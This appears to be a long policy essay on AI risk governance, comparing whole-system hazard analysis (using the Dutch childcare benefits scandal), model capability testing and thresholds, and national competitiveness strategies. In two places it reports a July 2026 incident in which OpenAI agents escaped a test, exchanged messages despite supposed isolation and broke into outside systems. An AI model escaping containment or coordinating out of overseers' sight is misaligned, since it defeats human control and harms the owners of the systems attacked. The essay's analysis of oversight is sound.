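An analyst studying a whole system needs a way to decide what to look at. Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts with the harm to be prevented and works back to the decisions that could cause it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good case to try it on because official inquiries documented it in detail. The inquiries did not use STPA, but their findings fit its steps.

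Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle the final amount with the tax authority later. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits office used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators, which it judged unlawful and discriminatory. The regulator also found that in May 2018 the office still held second-nationality records for about 1.4 million people that it should have deleted years earlier. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

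Many other families came under suspicion without the model being used. Fraud teams investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families in one such case. Parents who had missed a small payment or lacked a receipt could have to repay a full year's benefit, and some ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed to the harm, and the government resigned the next month. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000.

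An analyst who applied STPA to this system would go through five steps:

1. List the losses, which are the outcomes the system must prevent. Here an honest family could lose money it needs, or officials could treat people worse because of their origin. Paying fraudsters is a loss too, and it was the one that the benefits office concentrated on.
2. Identify the hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines these as states of the system that lead to a loss under the worst conditions. The benefits office was in such a state whenever it could demand repayment out of proportion to a parent's mistake. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the office must never reclaim more than the mistake justifies.
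3. Map who controls what, and what information comes back to them. Parliament wrote the law, ministers set priorities, managers instructed staff, the model chose files for checking, staff stopped payments and judges could overturn decisions. Objections, appeals and internal warnings should have told all these people when something was going wrong.
4. Look for unsafe decisions. Someone can take a harmful action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or carry on too long. Officials stopped payments because of a suspicion about an agency, often failed to tell parents which documents were missing, and took far too long to decide on objections. The highest administrative court went on upholding full repayment until October 2019.
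5. Work out why a reasonable person might have made each of those decisions. Ministers were under pressure to be tough after news broke in 2013 that gangs had claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians who didn't live in the country. Amnesty International found that staff who reviewed a flagged application got no explanation of its score. Warnings also failed to change anything. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised it to compensate parents in one of the group cases, and it did not follow her advice.

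A better model would have fixed little of this. Even if the software had ignored nationality and flagged only parents who had made a mistake, the law, as officials and judges then read it, would still have turned a small mistake into a ruinous debt. This makes the case a very strong example for the whole-system view. Model testing would still have been useful, because a simple audit of the model's inputs would have found the nationality indicator, probably much sooner than a study of the entire benefits system.

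The exercise also looks easier in hindsight than it would have been. An analyst in 2013 would have had to imagine the failures and losses that are now known, while politicians were demanding action on fraud. No manager at the benefits office could have changed the law or how the courts interpreted it.

Two institutional changes followed. In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a public register in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, although it did not make entries compulsory. In January 2023 the Data Protection Authority set up a department to coordinate the oversight of algorithms among regulators and report on risks that affect several sectors. This gave one body the duty to track such risks, while other regulators kept their powers over their own sectors.

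The register mainly provides information. Citizens can learn from it that an office uses a risk model and that a staff member reviews the results. Someone would have to visit the office to learn whether that person has the time and evidence to disagree with the model. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that a similar scandal could happen.

### What past disasters can teach

Most of the lessons of system safety came from accidents, and two papers from 2026 apply them to AI companies. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) find six failings that recur across disasters: organisations misjudge risks, reward the wrong behaviour, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto the people who operate it.

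Silicon Valley Bank is their example of suppressed bad news. A test by its risk staff showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. They return to the Uber crash as an example of misplaced responsibility. Prosecutors charged the backup driver with negligent homicide. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system.

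Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl to show that a disaster can happen when components work and operators follow procedure, but this example is weaker than some of their others. Although an international review in 1992 shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design, it still recorded that the operators had broken operating limits. The example still supports the broader point, because the design and the operators' actions were dangerous in combination.

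*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how people come to accept a breach of safety norms as normal because it hasn't yet led to disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for this process. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in booster rockets on space shuttle flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986, and every safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Eventually the engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe, when others should have had to prove that it was safe.

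Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this drift: pressure to deliver, false confidence from past success, organisational structures that keep warnings from decision-makers, and weakening independent oversight. They illustrate weakening oversight with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator. AI companies likewise write and run many of the evaluations meant to constrain them, and each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards.

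These comparisons are good evidence of how competent people can produce a disaster while following their organisation's rules, but poor evidence of how likely a disaster is. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which happens only after something has gone badly wrong. The sample includes no organisation that rushed, trusted its record and avoided disaster. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same process in five industries, but those studies had set out to apply Vaughan's idea, so they were likely to find it.

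Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have left AI companies, and the companies have revised their safety policies, but both could also happen at organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into outside systems. The incident shows that containment can fail, but not whether past success had made anyone complacent.

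They propose testing whether companies are learning or standards are drifting by tracking revisions to companies' safety policies. If companies are learning, the revisions should follow new evidence about safety, but if standards are drifting, they should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive. The policies are public, so researchers could start now.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether adding safeguards makes systems safer. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued that accidents are normal in complex, tightly connected systems, which suggests that extra safeguards may increase the danger by adding complexity. Leveson replied, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that a safeguard can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Removing the hazard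 is better still. In the Dutch case, this would have meant a law that made repayments proportionate, rather than another check on the fraud model.

It is not yet clear how well STPA works on AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) found surprisingly little empirical research on hazard analysis of whole AI systems. Kroll and colleagues ask whether Leveson's approach needs to change for software that learns from examples instead of following a written specification. They also worry that the more detailed an analysis becomes, the more easily people will mistake a system that passes it for a safe one.

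### Slow, local and hard to compare

Critics of this approach have a serious practical objection. Researchers might spend a year in one benefits office, only to find that the supplier has replaced the model. Their findings may not apply to a hospital, or even to a benefits office in another country. A benchmark can score dozens of models on the same scale in far less time, which will strongly appeal to a regulator with a small budget.

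Supporters reply that aviation and medicine had the same problem and built institutions to address it. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws three lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals: measures have to reflect real-world performance, people have to keep refining them, and somebody has to establish the institutions and norms for doing so. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to a shared system, where thousands of reports in a common format can reveal a fault that no single airline would notice. Medicine combines trials before approval with reports of side effects afterwards, because some harms are too rare to appear in a trial.

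In both fields, people can compare local evidence because they collect it in the same way. Some researchers want to do the same for AI. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a forum called FRAME that aims to combine large trials with structured observation of how people use AI at work. A related framework, *CIRCLE* (2026), combines field tests, attempts to break the system and long-term studies in a six-stage process, so that results are comparable between sites but still reflect local conditions. Success will depend on how many organisations let researchers in and agree to use the same measures. In November 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still listed the best way to evaluate AI in context as a topic for further research.

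The comparison with aviation and medicine is weaker in one respect, because AI products change faster. A pill stays chemically the same after approval, and an airline can't alter an aircraft's flight controls without permission, whereas an AI supplier may update a model every few weeks. But much of what an assessor studies changes slowly. The Dutch practice of reclaiming a full year's benefit lasted for years, and an assessor who had spotted it would not have had to start again each time the office updated its software.

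Governments could also save money by reserving full assessments for decisions that are serious and hard to reverse, such as stopping a family's income. Assessing AI where it is used is much less useful when nobody knows where that will be. If someone downloads a model to help plan an attack at home, inspectors can't visit as they could a benefits office.

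## The case for concentrating on model capabilities

People who want public bodies to prioritize testable hazards point out that evaluators can examine a model before its release, while no inspector can watch everyone who downloads it. They mostly mean three hazards: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattack, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. They argue that a government with few experts should begin with the dangers that it can measure and that could kill a great many people. Supporters of this view can still accept that competition makes companies careless and that a badly run benefits office can ruin families.

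### Why start with the model

Much of the appeal of concentrating on capabilities is that tests give results quickly. An evaluator can ask a finished model to break into a test computer and see within days whether it succeeds, whereas the Dutch benefits office harmed parents for years before anyone understood how. Other evaluators can repeat the test and also give it to the next model.

A test result also concerns a model that a particular company made, so a government can ask that company for a fix and check whether it worked. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper that sets structural risks aside, made a related point in an online discussion of Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Shah wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation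 was in the wrong. A company might therefore welcome having its failures called structural.

Supporters add that some harms would leave no time to learn from mistakes. A government can repeal a bad benefits rule and compensate the families it hurt, however slowly, but it can't recall an engineered virus or a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to act early on sudden harms, but it doesn't show that gradual ones matter less. Kulveit and colleagues think that a slow loss of human influence could be just as permanent.

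The remaining argument is about staff and money. The US government's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. A body that size can't study wages, elections and nuclear deterrence while also testing new models as they appear, and it would probably do all of them badly if it tried. But this only justifies a narrow mandate for the centre. The government still has to give the other work to somebody, and critics suspect that it won't.

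### From test to release decision

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or duties. A developer or government that sets one in advance can decide what result would be too dangerous to ignore without the pressure of an approaching launch date.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer worries its model could help untrained people make a biological weapon. It might proceed like this:

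1. The developer sets the threshold. It will add safeguards if the model raises novices' success at a harmless stand-in task by more than 10 percentage points, compared with using a search engine. Evaluators call this gain "uplift".
2. Evaluators run the test. They give 100 novices a search engine and another 100 the model with its refusals switched off. In the search engine group 12 people succeed, and in the model group 31 do. The uplift is 19 points, so the model has crossed the threshold.
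3. The developer adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, installs a filter in case the training fails, and guards the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) against theft.
4. Evaluators test again with 100 new novices and the protected model. This time 14 succeed, an uplift of 2 points.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model to everyone, to selected customers or to nobody.

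The second result is below the limit, but with groups this small the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the true uplift could still be slightly above it. A careful regulator would ask for a bigger trial. If the developer publishes the weights, an attacker can remove the safeguards, so the relevant figure is 19 points rather than 2. The methods are still developing, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift.

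The United States now has a threshold for AI models' hacking ability. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, after companies had built models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified test and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to "trusted partners", a group meant to include firms that run critical infrastructure.

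The sequence does not include a release decision. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly disclaims any power to license models or clear them in advance, so a developer whose model crosses the threshold can release it anyway. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. In terms of uptake, the order requires agencies to test models but does not require developers to act on the results.

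Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the threshold is sensible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. A companion paper, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. A named developer is easy to hold to account in principle, but only if somebody independent sees the evidence. The EU has gone further by attaching legal duties to its own list of risks.

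### Britain drops "safety" from the name

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with a much wider purpose. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. According to The Independent, its remit in early 2025 still included AI's wider effects on society, along with crime, security, the danger of AI becoming autonomous and how well safeguards worked.

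On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would test both open and closed models, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle also addressed loss of control, citing the first international report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves.

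The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle assigned these to other work in the same department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination". On paper, this is the division of labour that supporters of a narrow mandate recommend. The letter mentions sociotechnical work only once, to describe something the institute would leave to others.

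Officials played down the change. Fortune (2025) reported that Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" and that its chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters its focus had been on security "from the start". That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, was among those worried about what the government's institute would now neglect, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to the closer partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, arguing that putting AI models into national security systems creates security risks of its own because attackers can exploit the models' weaknesses.

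Kyle's letter ruled out work on bias and free speech but did not mention wider social effects, so it was unclear whether the institute would continue its broader research on society. The institute is still involved in at least some of this work because it helps run the secretariat of the international report. Helping an outside panel review evidence on society is useful, but it is a much smaller commitment than if the institute studied the problems itself.

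### Two new names in Washington

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name doesn't mean that the centre deals only with systems far beyond human ability.

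The centre's remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to help industry write voluntary standards, make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and evaluate model capabilities that might threaten national security. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not among the examples, although the wording leaves room for it. The word "demonstrable" favours hazards that already show up in tests, which is a drawback if evidence of a hazard arrives late.

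The centre must also examine foreign models for back doors, assess how many people are adopting them, and report on the state of international competition in AI. A structural analyst would want this information too, but the centre's purpose is different, because it must also guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation and help secure American dominance of international standards. An official could follow all these instructions without ever asking whether the competition itself was making anyone less safe.

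The centre's narrow mandate has not made it strong. ABC News reports that its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. Two former officials say that the White House has since asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring more money and attention, while others fear that politicians will soften or suppress unwelcome findings. If they do, testing will lose its main advantage, which is that it produces evidence other people can check.

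### Does "structural" sort anything?

One doubt about structural analysis is that the concept may be too broad to be useful. A ministry uses categories of risk to divide up work and money. If almost every AI risk has structural causes, calling a risk structural doesn't help the ministry decide who should handle it or how urgent it is.

The AI researcher David Krueger supplies the premise for this objection but rejects its conclusion. He wrote in 2023 that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He was criticizing the older division into accident and misuse, because he thinks "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and "misuse" calls to mind a villain who wants to destroy the world. He expects instead that somewhat selfish people will accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. If he is right, the fact that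 most risks are structural is a reason to study incentives more.

Other participants defended the older terms. Steven Byrnes argued that people need a way to distinguish an AI that does what its designers intended from one that does something they never wanted. Many newcomers hear "AI could kill everyone" and assume that somebody ordered it to. Yet Byrnes also described a case that fits neither term. Two countries each tell an AI to win a war, and both AIs obey, but the fighting between them kills everyone, which neither government intended.

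Sam Clarke, who posted *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* in 2022, later became less keen on the terminology, writing in reply to a reader's comment that it "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". When something goes wrong, the cause is often a mixture of bad intentions, incompetence and incentives. One could label each case by what mostly caused it, but Clarke thought it unclear what "mostly" would mean. This objection applies equally to "accident" and "misuse", so it isn't a reason to prefer those categories to "structural".

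The best reply is still the original essay's view of structure as a way of looking at risks. For example, using a model to write false news stories is misuse, but the essay suggests that researchers may have released the model because their reputations depend on publishing or because a journal required it. An evaluator can study this risk by measuring how persuasive the stories are, and a structural analyst can study the same risk by asking why the model was so easy to get.

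This reply works, but a government that accepts it can't sensibly create a structural risk team and expect every risk to fall either inside or outside that team's remit. It would do better to ask each existing team how incentives affect the hazard it already studies. The danger is that each team can easily leave that question to the others.

The essay also includes examples of risks that the word "structural" does distinguish from accidents and misuse. AI might make very large companies easier to coordinate, leaving markets with fewer competitors. It might also make surveillance more rewarding and gradually reduce privacy. In either case, a capability test wouldn't necessarily reveal anything wrong with the model.

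### What a capability test misses

Even for the hazards that supporters care about most, a model's abilities are only part of the danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for the most advanced systems. What such a system can do depends on its setting, the instructions people give it, the tools they connect to it and the other software it works with. The paper adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Users may also find conditions that evaluators didn't think to test.

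The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is a good example. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to exchange messages and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. A test of one agent could easily miss what hundreds can do together. Testing before release can prevent a great deal of harm, but only if the test itself is secure, and these agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time of the break-in.

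The harm also depends on the target. If a model can exploit a flaw in office software, a bank that installs updates overnight may be safe by morning, while a hospital whose old equipment can't run the update may be exposed for months. Estimating the harm requires studying how hospitals maintain their computers, and supporters of testing often consider that kind of local study too slow.

The risk also depends on who has the model. A model that can find software flaws can help security staff repair them or help criminals break in. The American order therefore lets trusted partners have powerful models early, but the Federation of American Scientists found no published criteria for who qualifies. A government that wants to give defenders a head start must judge organisations as well as models, and a benchmark can't assess whether an organisation should be trusted.

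Some harms require little capability. A fraudster can write a convincing message to a pensioner without the most powerful model, and the Dutch benefits office used software far simpler than a modern chatbot. A threshold designed for the most advanced models would have covered neither. Kyle's decision to include fraud in the British institute's work therefore extends its mandate beyond what thresholds can cover, and the criminal misuse team will have to study how criminals behave.

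Supporters can fairly answer that thresholds are meant to catch the worst dangers, and that evaluators can make their tests more realistic. They can add tools, let many agents work together, and run uplift trials, which measure what people achieve with the model's help. These changes bring capability testing closer to sociotechnical testing, but they still won't predict how a competitor will respond to a launch or what governments will do with the results. One official may take a high score on a hacking test as a sign that the model needs stronger safeguards, while another may conclude that the country must have a better model.

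## The case for national competitiveness and independence

Much of the world's AI policy comes from officials who see a rival's test scores and conclude that their own country needs a better model. They set out this policy in national AI strategies, which state the government's aims for AI, divide the work among ministries and usually commit money. Most researchers in this field define risk as harm that AI might do, but many of these officials worry more about having too little AI, or having only AI that belongs to others.

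Officials in Washington and London mostly fear falling behind, which makes caution look risky. Many African governments and India also fear depending on a few foreign companies and states for systems they can't build or inspect. Both fears are about power and incentives, so those who hold them are already reasoning structurally. But their remedies often include faster development and more national investment, which Kilian and others who study incentives would expect to intensify the race.

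### Why caution can look dangerous

Three of President Trump's advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, explain the fear of falling behind in their introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). They describe a race for "global dominance" and claim that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and reap the economic and military benefits. The argument is strongest if early leads last. Once hospitals, factories and armies have organised their work around one country's chips and models, switching is expensive, so a country that delays briefly now could lose its influence for decades. Jedlička's example of the railway gauge, which Britain settled in 1846 and then kept, supports this point.

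A lead may also give early warning of danger. Suppose an American company builds a model that can break into power stations. If the government had slowed that company down, a foreign company might have built a similar model first, and American engineers would have learned about the danger from an attack. In a later chapter of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in full by AGORA, the White House calls the risks in American models "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess".

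The plan also quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that heavy regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". A large company can afford the lawyers to deal with a licensing system that would put a start-up out of business. If Vance is right, a cautious government could end up concentrating power in a few companies, one of the outcomes structural analysts most want to avoid.

In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the technology investor Matt Clifford calls investing in and preparing for AI a "crucial asymmetric bet". He admits that nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years, but thinks the risks of investing and preparing too little "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite". He argues that Britain will still benefit from using today's systems if progress slows, but that people in other countries will make the decisions about science, technology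 and work if progress continues and Britain has no stake in it.

A hypothetical example shows why the bet is attractive. Suppose a government can invest £10 billion and get back £60 billion if AI keeps improving or £6 billion if it stalls. If p is the probability that AI keeps improving, the expected profit in billions of pounds is 60p + 6(1 − p) − 10, or 54p − 4. This is positive whenever p is above about 7%, so the government should invest even if it thinks progress will very probably stall.

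The calculation leaves out any danger that the investment itself creates. Suppose that, if AI keeps improving, the extra spending adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing £3 trillion, roughly a year of Britain's output. The expected profit falls to 24p − 4, which is positive only if p is above 17%. If the spending adds two percentage points, the bet loses money at every value of p. So the argument depends heavily on how much danger one country's investment adds. Britain's may well add very little, because Britain is a small part of the race. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, so Clifford's reasoning is weaker when an American official uses it.

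### The American plan and what followed

The American plan treats the race as a reason to act rather than as a hazard to examine. In the introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio write that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The plan does call for regular comparisons of how quickly American and foreign security agencies are adopting AI. The president would learn from these who is ahead, but the plan gives nobody the job of working out whether the competition is making AI more dangerous. On the race, it therefore reaches only the lowest level of uptake, a mention. It covers unknown dangers in general in one sentence, with a promise to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

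The plan gives jobs much more attention. Its introduction promises that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it, yet the plan also proposes retraining for people whom AI displaces. It assigns the Department of Labor a research hub that would "conduct scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels". This is structural analysis that a named department has a duty to carry out, but neither the department nor Congress is obliged to respond if the hub finds that wages are collapsing.

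Other actions would speed up the processes that worry Kulveit and colleagues. The AGORA copy includes an instruction to the Pentagon to list work that AI could take over. Once a task has been automated successfully, the Pentagon should try to "permanently transition that workflow to the AI-based implementation as quickly as practicable". This would be hard to reverse if the military had dismissed the people who knew how to do the work. The White House also recommends a "try-first" culture for American industry. It suggests withholding some AI funding from states whose rules might hinder its use, so a state that wanted stricter rules would have to give up money that its neighbours receive.

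The White House is firmer about deliberate misuse. It wants any institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it asks for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The administration therefore accepts binding rules when the threat is a deliberate attacker, but it has no comparable rule for competitive pressure on developers.

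In October 2026, the government website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* still presented the plan as the national strategy, alongside several later orders. The most relevant is Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified hacking test and early government access to powerful models. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, but the final order cut this to 30 after industry complained. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled the first signing because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way".

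The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also includes defensive measures. It creates a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and it aims to get protective tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This is sensible because some organisations are less prepared than others for a new capability. The measures address the consequences of quick releases but not the reasons for them.

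On 29 September 2026, AI industry leaders came to the White House to sign a one-page accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. A promise that binds all the main American competitors at once is close to what structural analysts ask for. But Trump called it "morally binding" and the companies police themselves, so a company that breaks the promise to win a contract risks little more than embarrassment.

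Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Basu notes that on the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord mentions possible future laws, so it may become stronger, but it does not yet impose a duty because nobody can enforce it.

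### Britain's plan, a year later

Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", which combines the fear of falling behind with the fear of dependence. He recommended a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030. Most of Britain's computing power would still be private or foreign, but a small public share would keep critical services running if the market were disrupted. He also wanted public facilities to use hardware from several suppliers so that the government would not be locked in to any one of them.

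The prime minister, Keir Starmer, endorsed the plan in the UK government's formal response, observing that "this race is speeding up". In the endorsement, he mentions the race only in that sentence, as a reason to move fast, and does not examine its effect on safety.

Concern about dependence has led to much more action. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from January, ministers claim to have met 38 of the plan's 50 commitments. They have set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to back British companies, and it has "already started investing". However, £500 million is small compared with what American companies spend. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, seemed to accept this at an event covered in The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, where she said of data centres, "We shouldn't try to outrun the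 US or China". By June, the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026) was describing a growing focus on sovereign capabilities.

On employment, ministers created a unit to give "timely advice on when new policies should be implemented across government", with a panel of experts from business and trade unions. Its duty to analyse is better than its American counterpart because the unit must also say when the government should act. Ministers may not follow that advice, because they also want Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and a finding that employers should slow down would conflict with that goal.

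The progress report also clears up some of the doubt about the AI Security Institute's social research, which Kyle's letter had left out. Ministers gave the institute £240 million for testing, basic safety research and "societal resilience", and they cite its study of how AI persuades people. So the institute has kept part of its broader work despite its narrower name. Regulators must publish plans for enabling safe AI innovation and report on them every year, which encourages them to consider obstacles to growth at least as much as harm.

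### Why dependence can look dangerous

A country may worry about who leads in AI even if it doesn't want to lead itself. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 top AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. Companies in the same two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and a few countries control essential supplies for making AI chips.

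These figures are easy to overstate. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026) added them up and reported that two countries have about 90% of the computing power that trains the most capable systems. But the estimate covers a list of large clusters, and some are secret or unknown. Researchers at Epoch AI, who published the same percentages in 2025 from a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, thought it covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that two countries have most of this computing power.

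Influence over the rules is also concentrated. In 2024 an earlier UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as the Bletchley Declaration and the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none. These countries may still have AI policies of their own and a voice elsewhere. The UN's new panel, for example, includes scientists from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Senegal, though they serve as individuals and can't commit their governments.

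Dependence on a foreign supplier can become a problem even when the supplier behaves well. For example, a health ministry might pay an overseas company $20 million a year for an AI system to schedule operations. At first it could easily switch to another company. After three years, its staff would have learned the system and its hospitals would have rebuilt their records around it, so switching would cost $60 million. Over a five-year contract, the supplier could then raise its price by almost $12 million a year before switching became cheaper. The supplier's government would also have some power over the hospitals, because it could restrict exports during a dispute.

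Lack of expertise may be a bigger problem than lack of money. The United Nations panel says that most member states depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". A ministry without expert staff can't tell whether its scheduling system works badly for patients who speak a minority language, and it will probably hear about faults from the company that sold the system. The panel adds that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so a wealthy country with many customers for AI can be dependent in this way too.

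The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, responds to this problem. It sets out an Africa-centred approach for 2025 to 2030 that emphasises local data, skills, computing infrastructure and systems that work in African languages. It also encourages countries to cooperate, which makes sense because few could pay for large data centres alone. The strategy connects dependence to causes that governments could change, but it can't bind the Union's 55 members. Nobody has an enforceable duty until a government writes its own laws and finds its own money.

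India has more money and a much larger technology industry. Its AI Governance Guidelines, published by the electronics and IT ministry in November 2025, list systemic risk as a category and give the example of market concentration or geopolitical instability disrupting the AI supply chain. This sense of "systemic" is closer to the one used in banking than to the EU's or the international report's. The guidelines recommend a governance group drawn from several ministries, an expert committee, a safety institute, and a risk framework based on evidence of harm in India. They propose no new general AI law for now, and one of their seven principles puts innovation ahead of restraint.

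The guidelines are voluntary, so they only analyse the risk and suggest who should deal with it. India's government has acted on dependence through a separate programme, the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises access to tens of thousands of AI chips for researchers and start-ups. The programme makes Indian developers less dependent on foreign cloud services, but they remain about as dependent on foreign hardware because most of the chips come from American companies.

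American strategists also talk about dependence. The AGORA copy of the Action Plan includes a programme to export complete packages of chips, models and applications, partly to stop rivals from "making our allies dependent on foreign adversary technology". The accompanying order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), aims to have American technology, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide" and to secure continued dominance. A minister in Nairobi might reasonably prefer an American supplier to a Chinese one, or the reverse, but would still depend on a foreign supplier, which could leave the hospital scheduler in the position just described.

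### China's framework

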